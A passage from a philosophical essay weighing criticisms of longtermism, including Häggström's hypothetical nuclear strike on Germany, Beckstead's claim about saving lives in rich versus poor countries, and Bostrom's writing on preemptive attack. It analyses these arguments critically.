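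But leaving out future people doesn't fully solve the problem. Anyone who counts only the living, but accepts that we may do whatever has the greatest expected value, must still approve of destroying Germany if the lunatic's chance of success is above about 1%. At 2%, for example, the expected death toll among people now alive would be 160 million, about twice the number the strike would kill.

The last row follows Häggström's own suggestion that annihilating Germany would destabilize world politics and raise the risk of a global nuclear war by more than one in a million. If the strike removes a risk of one in a million and adds a risk of two in a million, it does more harm than good, even by the standards of a president willing to use any means. The harm outweighs the good once the added risk reaches about 0.99 in a million, and a nuclear attack on a NATO member would surely add far more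 than that. Balwit makes the general point that longtermism doesn't recommend acts that would damage the long-term future.

This calculation gives the right answer, but for an odd reason. The deaths of 83 million Germans account for less than 1% of the net loss, and the rest comes from the added danger to humanity. Most people would say that killing them is wrong mainly because of what it does to them. And if the example is changed so that the strike adds no risk, the calculation favours the strike again.

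A real president couldn't change the story, and would have to estimate the side effects of a nuclear strike to within about one in a million. Early in the 2013 paper, Bostrom gives a reason to distrust such estimates: when an analyst calculates that a risk is extremely small, the probability of a crucial flaw in the analysis may be much greater than the calculated risk. The CIA's figure for the lunatic is open to the same doubt, and could be much too low. Someone maximizing expected value would still have to act on a best guess, so this uncertainty makes the argument hard to apply but not invalid.

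### Häggström's answer and Torres's use of the example

Häggström didn't want to rely on the danger to world stability, because he wondered whether we can trust world leaders to understand such points. He concluded that "there are things that you simply cannot do", however much future value is at stake, but he remained broadly in favour of longtermism.

Torres reprinted the passage in the Aeon essay and later called it an excellent example. In the rejoinder to Balwit, Torres accepts the label "longtermist", though "not the sort that could provide reasons to nuke Germany". Häggström had already complained about this use of his work in *Phil Torres' article*, a 2021 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the Current Affairs piece. Another reader had written there that Häggström generally agreed with longtermism and had offered the example to show how not to practise it, and that Torres knew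 this. Häggström confirmed it and added that Torres had repeatedly cited him in a way that gave "the misleading impression" that he shared Torres's opposition. He said the two had discussed the matter at length in 2020, but Torres "showed no sympathy for my complaints".

Torres didn't hide Häggström's sympathies in the Aeon essay. Balwit quotes its remark that Häggström "perplexingly" tends otherwise to speak favourably of longtermism. But valuing the far future while refusing to kill for it isn't perplexing. Häggström has a fair complaint if readers came away thinking that he had rejected longtermism. That doesn't weaken the example, and Torres can fairly use it against any version of longtermism that lacks Häggström's constraint against killing for the sake of the far future.

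Häggström has since become less interested in arguments from future generations. In the 2025 paper he says longtermism has "a lot going for it", but he now considers it an "impractical detour" when AI threatens to kill people already alive. In 2026 he again expressed unease about Bostrom, this time over a calculation that leaves out future generations.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom asks when to develop AI that far surpasses human abilities, considering only the interests of existing people. He concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, because everyone now alive will otherwise die within decades and such an AI might extend their lives enormously. In a much simplified version, someone with 40 years left should prefer a 5% chance of living another 1,000 years, which gives 50 years on average. Häggström reports that, under some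 assumptions, launching immediately is optimal in Bostrom's model even if the probability of disaster is 95%.

Bostrom says he is leaving the interests of possible future people for later work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause", since it lets Bostrom answer critics by saying that he was only working out where one perspective leads. Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions getting people's consent, which he thinks should come from at least a solid majority of the world's population. The paper does support Bostrom's defenders in one respect, since he tries out different theories of value without committing himself to any. But Häggström's complaint also applies to the 2013 calculations, because a philosopher who publishes a calculation about billions of lives also chooses whether to discuss what we may morally do to people.

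### Whether every consequentialist has the same problem

In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, Belfield calls the charge that longtermism could justify mass killing a classic objection to consequentialism. He has in mind cases such as runaway trolleys, or a Colosseum crowd so large that its enjoyment outweighs the agony of the victims. The classic replies are to dispute the hypothetical case or to point out that other moral views permit the same act. Belfield also finds the accusation odd because longtermists attach so much importance to peace and disarmament.

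He has a point that other moral views share this problem. People who defend the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki often argue that it prevented more deaths than it caused, and people who aren't longtermists can find that persuasive. But longtermism still has the problem, and counting future lives makes it worse. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, destroying Germany has the greater expected value when the threat to humanity exceeds about 1%. If 10¹⁶ future lives count, a threat of one in 120 million is enough, which is more than a million times smaller.

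Torres thinks it also matters who would benefit. They imagine a runaway trolley that will hit nobody if it stays on its track but will indirectly prevent five people from ever being born. A bystander could divert it onto another track, where it would kill one person. A total utilitarian should divert it if all six lives would be equally good, but someone who counts only actual people should not.

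In another of Torres's examples with the same structure, Joey hides a nuclear bomb that will kill a million people in 1,000 years, and Suzy creates a technology that will prevent a million births at that time. Torres grants that many moral theories would permit torturing Joey to stop him, under unrealistic conditions such as perfect knowledge that torture would work. But they would never permit torturing Suzy. Someone who cares only about total wellbeing has no reason to treat the two cases differently if the same amount is at stake.

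These examples are a problem for people who combine total utilitarianism's theory of value with the any-means premise. Belfield is right that longtermists needn't combine them, since they can defend their concern for the future on other grounds. Longtermists who are strict consequentialists are therefore committed to permitting mass killing, at least in imaginary cases where it really would reduce the risk, but longtermism itself doesn't imply this.

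A critic might instead reject the argument at an earlier step, by denying that the far future has so much value. Wilkinson argues that this denial has an unwelcome implication, which he illustrates with two outcomes. In the first, people alive now have excellent lives and a much larger number of future people have lives that are merely okay. In the second, the present generation has the okay lives and future people have the excellent ones. The future people are different individuals in each outcome, because any large change in history alters who is born. If there are enough future people, the second outcome has more total wellbeing, a higher average and less inequality.

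Anyone who denies that it is better must think that something else matters in comparing outcomes. Torres could reply that it also matters whether anyone is worse off, and that nobody is worse off for missing a life they would never have had. Wilkinson acknowledges the appeal of this idea but thinks it creates serious problems elsewhere. Someone who rejects the any-means premise can avoid the conclusion about Germany without taking a side in this dispute.

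### How much a side constraint can withstand

Greaves and MacAskill allow for side constraints in the principle they use to get from what is best to what we ought to do. Under this principle, we ought to choose an option that is close to the best if a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side constraint applies, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. They allow that some acts, perhaps including torture, may be wrong no matter how much is at stake. Their examples are a philanthropist deciding where to give and a graduate choosing a career, neither of whom has to hurt anyone. This version of longtermism therefore does not settle whether bombing Germany would be permissible.

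Critics can ask how firm the exception is. Greaves and MacAskill support their principle by noting that moral rules seem to give way as the stakes rise. Kant held that we may not lie even to save a friend's life, and they think morality must be more sensitive to the stakes than that. If one life can override the rule against lying, perhaps 10 billion expected lives can override the rule against killing. Their principle is only that high stakes can override comparatively minor considerations, so it neither implies this conclusion nor rules it out.

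Many people who believe in side constraints think killing becomes permissible if it saves enough lives. Suppose we may kill one innocent person only if that saves at least a million. Killing 83 million Germans would then have to save at least 83 trillion people, and the lunatic threatens only 10 billion expected lives, so the strike remains forbidden. But if the lunatic's chance of success is 1%, the expected loss is 100 trillion lives and the strike becomes permissible. If we use Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² lives instead, even a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 10⁴⁶ expected lives, which would exceed any threshold a person could seriously propose.

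An absolute constraint like Häggström's avoids this difficulty, but it forbids killing one innocent person even to save all 8 billion people alive. A longtermist could instead keep the threshold and exclude people who may never exist, on the ground that they have no claim on us to be created. Greaves and MacAskill resist a broader version of this idea. Most of the people whom climate change will harm aren't born yet, and any policy to limit it will change who is born, so ignoring them would leave governments with almost no duty to act. This is a good reason to count future people when deciding whom to help, but it isn't a reason to kill on their behalf, and one can consistently count them only in the first decision.

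Balwit describes some less formal safeguards, saying that longtermists are unusually careful not to cause harm and strongly emphasize moral uncertainty, which means taking several moral theories seriously at once. Their carefulness is relevant to the charge that longtermism influences people to do harm, but it doesn't change what the doctrine implies.

Moral uncertainty would protect the Germans only if the theories that forbid killing them are given something like a veto, or at least much more weight than the number of deaths. If the president gives total utilitarianism only a 1% chance of being true and multiplies the future lives at stake by that chance, the strike would still save 100 million expected lives, more than the 83 million it would kill.

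### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

One can also resist the argument by denying that tiny probabilities should decide what we do, however much is at stake. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people on average, but whoever takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die. Philosophers call it fanaticism to insist on such gambles. Greaves and MacAskill regard this objection as one of the most plausible reasons the case for strong longtermism might fail. Balwit notes that Bostrom was among the first longtermists to warn against simply following expected value.

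Häggström's more ordinary example is crossing a street. Each crossing carries a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. Häggström puts this chance above 10⁻³⁰. If 10⁵² future lives are at stake, even a chance of 10⁻³⁰ amounts to 10²² expected deaths, and nobody could live by such calculations. Häggström thinks that expected deaths deserve very serious weight, but he won't declare a one-in-a-million risk to humanity morally prohibited on the basis of an expected-value calculation alone.

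Ignoring small probabilities causes problems of its own. Greaves and MacAskill cite a result by Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas, in which someone starts with a large, certain benefit, trades it for a gamble with a very slightly lower probability of a far bigger prize, and keeps making the same kind of trade. Each trade looks like an improvement, but after enough of them the chance of winning anything is tiny. To avoid fanaticism, one must either refuse some trade along the way, however much the prize grows and however little the probability falls, or accept that a series of improvements can leave us with something worse. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively conclude that worries about fanaticism don't defeat their argument.

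Even if they do defeat it, the Germany example may survive, because one in a million isn't an especially small probability. Greaves and MacAskill note that cycling 35 miles carries about that risk of death, and that wearing a helmet doesn't seem fanatical. Belfield argues that the actual probabilities in debates about existential risk are much larger. He cites Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century, and suggests that good policies, such as strong arms control, could reduce the risk by 1 to 10%.

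That is a reasonable answer to the complaint that longtermists chase remote possibilities, but it makes the argument about atrocities harder to dismiss. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would save 80 million expected lives even if only people alive today count, and 100 trillion if 10¹⁶ future lives count. The more confident longtermists are that they can reduce the risk this much, the more they need a firm limit on the means they use.

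## Beckstead's passage on saving lives in rich and poor countries

Even if we must never kill for the sake of the future, we still have to decide whom to save first. Nick Beckstead's passage is about that choice, and the dispute over the passage depends on the difference between intrinsic and instrumental value. Something has intrinsic value if it is valuable in itself, and instrumental value if it is valuable because of its effects. In an epidemic, a hospital might vaccinate nurses first only because healthy nurses will save other people, without any assumption that nurses' lives have more intrinsic value.

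### The passage in the thesis

In his Rutgers University doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) argues that what matters most from a global perspective is doing what is best for humanity's path over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. He says he is not very confident in this conclusion, but thinks it could well be true and that most thoughtful people don't take it seriously enough.

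The passage is on page 11, in a section on why the question matters in practice. Beckstead calls the fairly predictable, short-run results of a good deed its proximate benefits. If somebody cures a child's blindness, the proximate benefit is the child's better life. The ripple effects are everything that follows, such as what the child later produces, what the parents do with their free time, and what the people they affect do in turn. He writes that nobody knows how far the ripple effects of ordinary actions reach or how positive they are. So nobody knows whether the best way to shape the far future is broad, like improving education, or targeted, like stopping an asteroid.

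If broad approaches are best, he says, it would be important to learn which good deeds have the largest ripple effects, and he warns that the answers can be surprising. His first example is factory farming. He believes that reducing animal suffering there does very little to shape the far future, so he now considers it much less important, compared with other things, than he used to.

Beckstead's next example is that saving lives in poor countries may have significantly smaller ripple effects than saving lives in rich ones, because richer countries have substantially more innovation and their workers are much more productive. He writes that saving a life is about equally important in either place by ordinary humanitarian standards, but he "now" finds it "more plausible" that rescuing someone in a rich country is "substantially more important", "other things being equal". He then turns to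 targeted approaches and lists some open questions about them.

Beckstead is giving his own opinion here, not reporting what someone else's theory implies. "Now" means since he accepted the argument about the far future. "More plausible" is weaker than "true", but he does lean towards the claim.

Beckstead says early in the thesis that he uses "important" only for good and bad consequences for the world in general, and that he won't address justice, special obligations or how much the present generation should sacrifice. He therefore ranks outcomes in the sentence and makes no claim about whom anyone ought to save. Still, he put it in a section about practical significance, so he evidently thought such rankings could matter to what people do.

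"Other things being equal" means that Beckstead is comparing saving one life in a rich country with saving one life in a poor country, at the same cost, with the same chance of success and for people of the same age. In reality the costs are very different, but Beckstead doesn't mention this in the passage. A sentence about cost would probably have prevented much of the later anger.

He returns to the example on page 72, where he says that the difference in ripple effects "wouldn't normally get much weight in deciding which lives to save". He is describing common practice here, though the line could be read as a disclaimer. He goes on to say that anyone who accepts his reasoning should think much more carefully about ripple effects.

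### Testing the premises

The argument needs a premise that Beckstead doesn't state in the passage, which is the fourth one here:

1. Most of the value of saving a life comes from its effects on later generations.
2. People in richer countries innovate more and produce more.
3. So saving a life in a richer country has larger effects on later generations.
4. Those effects are good.
5. So saving a life in a richer country is substantially more important, other things being equal.

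Beckstead supports the first premise with the history of economic growth, in which gains build on earlier gains. At 2% a year, a gain of $1 becomes about $52 after 200 years. But two centuries of growth don't show that the effects of saving one life will last for millions of years. Beckstead himself says that somebody else would have invented the light bulb if Thomas Edison hadn't. An extra inventor may therefore only speed up progress, which Beckstead considers less important in itself than reducing existential risk.

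The second premise is true on average, but the argument depends on how much difference one more person makes. A worker in a rich country produces more partly because of the machines, roads and courts there, which would remain if the worker died. The gap between countries also changes over time. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then co-director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, applied the argument to the twelfth century in a comment on *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*. It would have favoured saving someone in what is now Turkey, which was far ahead in science and technology, over someone in war-ravaged Britain. He added that even this choice could have turned out wrong, because the Mongols later wiped out much of the progress.

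The unstated premise is the weakest, and Beckstead supplies the best reason to doubt it. Later in the thesis he estimates what would happen if the world got through the next century's development in 99 years instead of 100. He supposes a 1% chance of a war between major nuclear powers, a 1% chance that it becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that this causes extinction. If moving faster makes the initial war 1% less likely, the risk of extinction falls by

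1% × 1% × 1% × 1% = 10⁻⁸.

Beckstead puts humanity's expected future at 10¹⁰ years, so the faster year is worth 100 expected years of civilization. But he says he is open to someone else calculating that it would shorten the expected future by 100 years instead. He doubts only that the good and bad effects cancel out.

If faster development does more harm than good, the other premises support the opposite conclusion, that saving a life in a poor country is better for the far future. Torres gives a reason to take this possibility seriously, though they present it as a complaint about fairness. They think the risk of extinction per century has risen from almost nothing two centuries ago to perhaps 15 to 25%, and that people in the Global North are almost entirely responsible. If so, the innovation that Beckstead counts in favour of rich countries also produced most of the danger. Ó hÉigeartaigh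 also worries that inequality makes societies unstable and that widening it might have bad ripple effects.

Higher fertility in poor countries could also reverse the result. If a girl whose life is saved in a poor country has four children, and her descendants do the same, she will have 64 great-grandchildren. A girl saved in a rich country, with an average of 1.5 children per person, would have about 3.4. A total utilitarian who expects all these people to have good lives has a strong reason to save the girl in the poor country.

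This objection has limits, because birth rates fall as countries develop, and parents who lose fewer children often choose to have fewer. It also applies better to total utilitarianism than to the thesis, because Beckstead estimates the value of the future by dividing history into long periods and adding up how well each one goes, without assuming that a period with more people is better. But the extra descendants still matter in his approach, since some of them will also be inventors.

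A reply to *Valuing lives instrumentally leads to uncomfortable conclusions*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the passage, contains another argument for the opposite conclusion. According to the reply, the average person in Luxembourg uses 15 times as many resources as the average person in Gambia and leaves less for later generations. These objections don't prove that saving lives in poor countries has better long-run effects, but given all of them, "substantially more important" is much too confident for an argument that rests on a single sentence about innovation and productivity.

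### How cost changes the comparison

Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for malaria bednets works out at about $4,000 per life. If saving a life in a rich country costs $2 million, a donor with that much money can save either 500 people in a poor country or one in a rich country. Saving the one person is as good only if the ripple effects of that rescue are worth 499 lives more than the ripple effects of the 500 rescues combined. The table measures these effects in lives.

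| Ripple effects of each rescue in the poor country | Ripple effects needed from the one rescue in the rich country |
|---|---|
| 0 | 499 |
| 10 | 5,499 |
| 1,000 | 500,499 |

When ripple effects are large, those of the rescue in the rich country must be about 500 times larger than those of the rescue in the poor country for a donation to do as much good there. If ripple effects were proportional to what a worker produces, and workers in the rich country produced 50 times as much, the donor would still do at least ten times as much good in the poor country. One commenter on Belfield's post made the same point without numbers, saying that donors should still focus on poor countries unless the ripple effects offset the difference in cost.

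Cost doesn't always determine where aid should go. Suppose a health agency has a limited stock of vaccine, and each dose costs the same and prevents as many deaths wherever the agency sends it. Other things are equal in that case, and Beckstead's ranking favours the rich countries. Anyone who is appalled by that result objects to the ranking itself, and pointing out that bednets are cheap doesn't answer that objection.

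### The charge of white supremacy

In the mini-book, Torres says longtermism would favour giving to the rich over giving to people in extreme poverty, and that this reinforces "racial subordination" and maintains "a normalized White privilege". Torres uses "white supremacy" as some legal scholars do, to mean a political, economic and cultural system in which white people overwhelmingly control power and material resources. A person can help maintain such a system without believing that white people are superior. In the rejoinder to Balwit, Torres recommends showing Beckstead's whole chapter to a professor who studies white supremacy, and says they reached their own conclusion this way.

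The ordinary meaning is very different. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes it as the belief that white people are superior and should dominate others, and a willingness to use violence to act on this belief. He says Torres has usually not defined the term and has insulted people for not knowing the academic sense. The mini-book does define it. Ó hÉigeartaigh is Irish, from a culture that colonialism harmed deeply, and he found the accusation so upsetting that he couldn't continue the discussion. Another commenter, Pablo, asked people to stop using the term because most readers don't know the technical meaning and the everyday one arouses strong emotions.

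Nothing in the passage supports the charge in the ordinary sense. Beckstead compares countries by wealth and doesn't mention race, and his reasoning would favour Singapore or Qatar over Moldova. But this doesn't fully answer the charge in the academic sense, which concerns effects. Most people in poor countries aren't white, and many rich countries have white majorities. If governments distributed vaccines by Beckstead's ranking, they would deepen a racial inequality even if nobody intended it.

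Some readers who liked the thesis conceded part of this. Dylan Balfour, commenting on Belfield's *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, thought the label could apply in the scholarly sense, but insisted that Beckstead himself was not a white supremacist. Balfour had looked up the passage and found that its context didn't significantly change its meaning. A reader who had put the mini-book on a course syllabus called the passage "very objectionable" as written, and wanted Beckstead to warn that we should be wary of arguments for putting people like ourselves first.

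But the academic sense is so broad that it covers many ordinary policies. One reader of Torres's rejoinder pointed out that it could also apply to immigration restrictions, because these benefit citizens, who are more often white, at the expense of non-citizens, who are less often white. Some scholars would accept that, but a label this broad is a much weaker criticism of Beckstead than most people will assume. Torres could make the same criticism without the label, by saying that Beckstead's ranking would sometimes move help away from poor people, most of whom aren't white.

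Belfield replies that longtermists may give money to scientists or organizations in rich countries, but that they mean to benefit future generations. He finds it ironic to accuse a movement of white supremacy when it argues for people who have no vote or voice. This is a reasonable account of longtermists' motives, but it doesn't show that the policy is fair to the poor, since someone can argue for one powerless group at the expense of another.

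### Equal worth and unequal usefulness

In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Balwit answers that Beckstead regards lives in rich and poor countries as having the same intrinsic value. On this reading, the only difference is that a person in a rich country might be better placed to prevent a catastrophe or invent an important technology. Balwit adds that Beckstead's claim holds only if all else is equal, which it isn't, because the same donation saves more lives in poor countries.

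Balwit also points to Beckstead's own giving. In 2010 he joined Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and which then focused solely on global poverty. He founded its first American group and gave thousands of dollars to anti-poverty work while living on about $20,000 a year. Julia Wise, who corresponded with him around then, recalls that he gave 10% of his graduate stipend. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, adds that Beckstead had been a summer analyst at GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Given this conduct, it is unlikely that contempt for the poor explains the passage.

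However, Balwit softens the passage in places. Beckstead wrote "substantially more important", but Balwit says he finds it plausible that such a life is "potentially" more important. Balwit also says that the rest of the thesis doesn't deal with obligations to people in rich or poor countries, but Beckstead uses the example again on page 72.

Torres replies that nobody had accused Beckstead of thinking that rich people are intrinsically more valuable. Torres praises his donations as good and says the criticism is aimed at the idea. They also deny that the passage is a stray remark in a long thesis, because they think it follows directly from Beckstead's main argument. This last claim goes a little too far, since the main argument doesn't establish that innovation in rich countries is good for the far future.

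The remaining disagreement is whether the usefulness of a life should affect the decision to save it. One respondent to the Forum post argues that if all lives have the same intrinsic value and some have better further effects, then saving those lives does more good overall. To deny this, one would have to say that the less useful lives are worth more in themselves, by exactly enough to make up the difference. The respondent adds that what anyone should do about this is a separate question.

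In *The Mere Means Objection*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2023) gives a case in which a person's usefulness seems to matter. You have enough medicine to save either two children or one adult, and all three are about to die. The adult is a pharmacist who, if she survives, can make more medicine in time to save three other children. Saving her therefore leaves four people alive rather than two. Chappell thinks you should save the pharmacist, and that this gives her own life no extra weight because the extra weight comes from the three children she would save.

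The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that this kind of reasoning treats people "merely as means", because it involves rejecting those who cannot help others on the grounds that they are not useful. Chappell replies that Kamm fails to give equal weight to the three children whom the pharmacist would save. He asks us to imagine a machine that copies medicine in place of the pharmacist. Using the machine to save three children instead of two clearly wouldn't treat anyone as a mere means, he argues, and he can't see how it could be worse to save a pharmacist as well.

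Chappell doesn't discuss Beckstead, and his pharmacist case is much clearer than Beckstead's. We know that the pharmacist can make the medicine and which children need it, whereas Beckstead relies on national averages and on people who may live millions of years from now. Chappell also says that emergency doctors shouldn't judge their patients' social value, because such judgments are unreliable and reflect biases about privilege and status, and because a policy of making them would stigmatize people. These reasons apply at least as strongly to ranking patients by country. A utilitarian could therefore accept Beckstead's claim about consequences and still refuse to use it when choosing whom to save.

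The English philosopher William Godwin posed a similar choice in *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793). The palace of Archbishop Fénelon is on fire, and you can save only him or his chambermaid. Godwin says to save Fénelon, even if the chambermaid is your wife or mother. His first reason is that the archbishop has higher faculties and is capable of a more refined happiness, which makes his life worth more in itself. His second is that Fénelon may be about to write *Telemachus*, a book that will benefit thousands of readers.

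Beckstead uses only the second kind of reason. Someone who finds Godwin's snobbery repellent can reject his point about higher faculties but must still decide whether the book is a reason to save the archbishop. Godwin goes further than Beckstead by saying whom we ought to save. His example also concerns one man's work rather than the average output of a group.

Torres thinks that practical reasons for helping the poor can't rescue a theory that implies, even in principle, that we should care more about people in rich countries. Their remark about a theory that implies killing babies was an analogy for such a theory, which they say has gone wrong for the same reason. Starving people might also find it unsettling that they deserve help only because helping them happens to be cheap.

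Torres's phrase "care more" isn't quite what Beckstead claimed. A hospital can vaccinate nurses first without caring less about its patients. Any theory that counts long-run effects will also, in principle, favour saving lives in one country over another, unless the effects are exactly equal. For example, it will favour poor countries if their higher fertility outweighs the other effects.

Torres would have to say whether that result is just as bad. If it is, the objection is to letting usefulness decide who lives, and Torres sides with Kamm against both Chappell and Beckstead. If it isn't, the problem must be that the rich already have too much, or that they owe the poor something. Those are reasons of justice, which Beckstead said he was leaving out. They are a strong objection to acting on his ranking, but they don't show that he got the consequences wrong.

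### Bostrom's "feel-good projects"

In practice, donations diverted from poor people are more likely to go to research on existential risk than to patients in rich countries. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom recommends prioritizing existential risk in this way. He writes that unrestricted altruism is too rare for us to "fritter it away on a plethora of feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". If reducing existential risk does many orders of magnitude more expected good than the alternatives, he argues, "we would do well to focus on this most efficient philanthropy".

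Peter Singer, whose discussion Torres quotes, asks whether existential risk should take priority over causes such as helping the global poor and reducing animal suffering. He says that describing these causes as feel-good projects on which people fritter resources away is "harsh language". Torres, citing Singer, sums up the idea as "don't fritter away your resources on global poverty and animal welfare".

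Bostrom's two sentences don't name either cause. Singer added them, but his reading is reasonable. Bostrom thinks a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth more than a billion lives, and by that standard nearly every other charity has "suboptimal efficacy", including one that saves a life for $4,000. Bostrom also doesn't say that he means only vanity projects.

Singer's complaint about the wording is fair. "Feel-good" suggests that donors mainly want to please themselves. A parent who gives to malaria research after losing a child might be making a less efficient choice, but it would be insulting to call the gift a feel-good project. Bostrom's argument for choosing the most efficient charity doesn't depend on the term, and Singer could hardly object to the principle, since he has long urged donors to consider how much good their money does.

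Unlike Beckstead, Bostrom is giving advice here. The advice is conditional, but the rest of his paper argues that the condition holds. He advises on where to give and doesn't recommend taking anything away from anyone. Still, at $4,000 per life, moving $400 million from bednets to research on existential risk means that about 100,000 people die whom the bednets would have saved.

### Failing to help and doing harm

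Neither passage says that anyone may hurt the poor. Most people think the difference between harming people and failing to help them matters a great deal. A donor who gives to a museum instead of buying bednets lets someone die, but isn't a murderer. A side constraint against killing forbids the nuclear strike on Germany, but not Beckstead's ranking or Bostrom's advice. Torres's comparison with killing babies leaves out this difference.

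Strict consequentialists can't rely on the difference in principle, because they judge acts only by their outcomes. If saving one person in a rich country is better than saving one in a poor country, they would have to approve of killing the second to provide organs for the first, if the killing had no other bad effects. Beckstead's argument leads to that conclusion only with the any-means premise, which he doesn't assert. He says his conclusions also matter to people who give weight to moral considerations other than consequences.

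In 1991 Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed a notorious memo suggesting that polluting industries should move to poor countries, partly because illness and death cost less in lost earnings where wages are low. Summers later said that this passage was sarcastic. The memo's reasoning resembles Beckstead's in measuring part of the value of a life by what people produce, but the memo used it to suggest whom to expose to pollution rather than whom to help.

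Even so, neglect can be a serious wrong. Singer argued in 1972 that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing much, we ought to do it. Someone who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond does wrong, even though they didn't push the child in. Many effective altruists came to the movement through this argument, so they can't easily dismiss a complaint about neglect by saying that nobody is doing harm. Their better answer is that there isn't enough money to help everyone, and that a donor who prevents a pandemic also saves people.

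That answer works only if the donor owes the poor no more than anyone else. Torres describes people starving because of climate change that the Global North caused. If rich countries helped cause the hunger, then refusing to help is more like knocking a child into the pond and walking off to rescue somebody else. How much of the world's poverty rich countries helped cause is a historical question that estimates of ripple effects can't settle.

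## Bostrom's passages on preemptive attack and mass surveillance

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom argues that one country might have to attack another to prevent human extinction. In a 2019 paper, he describes a system for watching everyone on Earth. These passages are less famous than the line about "mere ripples", but they are stronger evidence for the charge that this writing endorses harmful means, because they concern what people should do and not just which outcomes are worse. In the passages where Beckstead compared the value of saving different lives and Bostrom advised donors, neither said that anyone may use force.

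Bostrom's passages on preemptive attack and mass surveillance are examples of conditional endorsement, which means approving of a harmful means if certain conditions hold. Suppose a ship's captain writes in the standing orders, "If fire reaches the fuel tanks and the crew can't put it out, flood the compartment, even if someone is still inside." The captain hopes never to drown a sailor and isn't ordering it now, but does approve of it in that situation. Whether the order is reasonable depends on how strict the conditions are, who decides whether they hold, and whether flooding the compartment would put out the fire.

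### The nanotechnology scenario

Section 9.3 of the 2002 paper is titled "Retain a last-resort readiness for preemptive action". Bostrom writes that agreement among the world's states is slow and often impossible, so a powerful nation or a coalition may one day need to act unilaterally "for its own and the common interest". This may mean violating another country's sovereignty before that country has attacked anyone.

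In Bostrom's example, a leading laboratory has just developed an assembler, a machine that can build a wide range of objects with atomic precision. People can already predict that dangerous replicators (tiny robots that copy themselves and could destroy the biosphere) will be much easier to build than a reliable defence against them. Designs for the replicators may be on the internet, and most of the research behind the assembler is public, so other laboratories will soon have their own. Bostrom predicts that the technology would spread to "rogue nations", hate groups and perhaps eventually lone psychopaths, and that sooner or later somebody would use it to destroy the biosphere.

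He describes a response in three stages:

1. Countries agree to limit the uses of assemblers, with thorough monitoring, until defences are ready. This needn't be a ban.
2. The coalition puts pressure on countries that refuse to join.
3. If all persuasion fails, the coalition threatens or uses force.

Bostrom treats such an attack as a grave step. But when doing nothing would probably end in existential catastrophe, he calls it "a responsibility that must not be abrogated", which makes the attack a duty rather than merely permissible. In his view, the need to prevent humankind's destruction overrides any normal moral prohibition against violating sovereignty.

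Bostrom also says that other countries must interpret the mere decision to develop the technology without sufficient regulation as "an act of aggression", because it endangers the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. The idea behind this is sensible, since someone who makes nerve gas in a flat endangers the neighbours without wanting to hurt them, and the police may break down the door to stop it. But aggression usually means using force against another state, and a government that refuses inspections because it distrusts the inspectors hasn't used force. Bostrom could have called the decision reckless and still argued for intervention.

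Bostrom also says the attack should be "no greater than is necessary" to reduce the threat to an acceptable level. He adds that it may even be appropriate to compensate the country's people, many of whom would bear little or no responsibility for their leaders' actions. These conditions exclude Häggström's strike on Germany, since the lunatic in that scenario has only a one-in-a-million chance of success.

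Bostrom took the scenario seriously, however. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first in his list of ways that humanity might suddenly go extinct. He ordered the list roughly by probability, though he offered the ordering mainly as a basis for discussion. He also wanted the public to consider in advance the moral case for a preemptive strike. Otherwise, he thought, democracies would find it hard to act before a visible demonstration of the danger, and the demonstration "might itself be the end".

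### Comparison with anticipatory self-defence

Governments have long claimed a right to strike first when an enemy is about to attack. The classic standard comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The United Nations Charter recognizes a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about whether this ever allows a state to strike first. The Security Council can also authorize force against a threat to peace.

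| Test | Usual requirement | Bostrom's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Imminence | An attack is about to happen | Loosened: somebody will cause a disaster "sooner or later" |
| Necessity | Nothing short of force would work | Largely met: persuasion and pressure come first |
| Proportionality | The harm is not excessive in relation to the threat | Partly met: minimum force, but no limit on deaths |
| Lawful authority | A right of self-defence or Security Council approval | Loosened: a powerful nation or coalition may act unilaterally |

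Many lawyers would call the strike Bostrom describes preventive rather than preemptive, because the danger lies further in the future. Israel carried out such a strike in 1981 when it bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor that it feared would be used to produce nuclear weapons, and the UN Security Council condemned the attack. Bostrom has a serious reason for loosening the test. A country can usually survive a first attack and then respond, but nobody would be left to respond after extinction.

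The imminence test also protects against mistakes, though, because it is easier to see an army gathering at a border than to predict what unknown people will do with a new machine. Bostrom avoids this difficulty by stipulating that "one can confidently predict" the disaster, but a real government would have to rely on intelligence reports and disputed forecasts. In 2003, two years after Bostrom published the first version of his paper, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly because of weapons that turned out not to exist.

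Bostrom's scenario largely meets the necessity test, but it is less clear that force would work. The research is public and the designs may be online, which makes the danger severe but also means that bombing one country's laboratories wouldn't eliminate it. In the next section of the paper, Bostrom says that it would be exceedingly difficult to make a ban on such technologies completely watertight, and that even a single breach could be terminal. He could answer that a strike only has to gain time for others to build defences. That answer is much stronger if the defences are two years away than if they are fifty years away and the coalition has to keep bombing.

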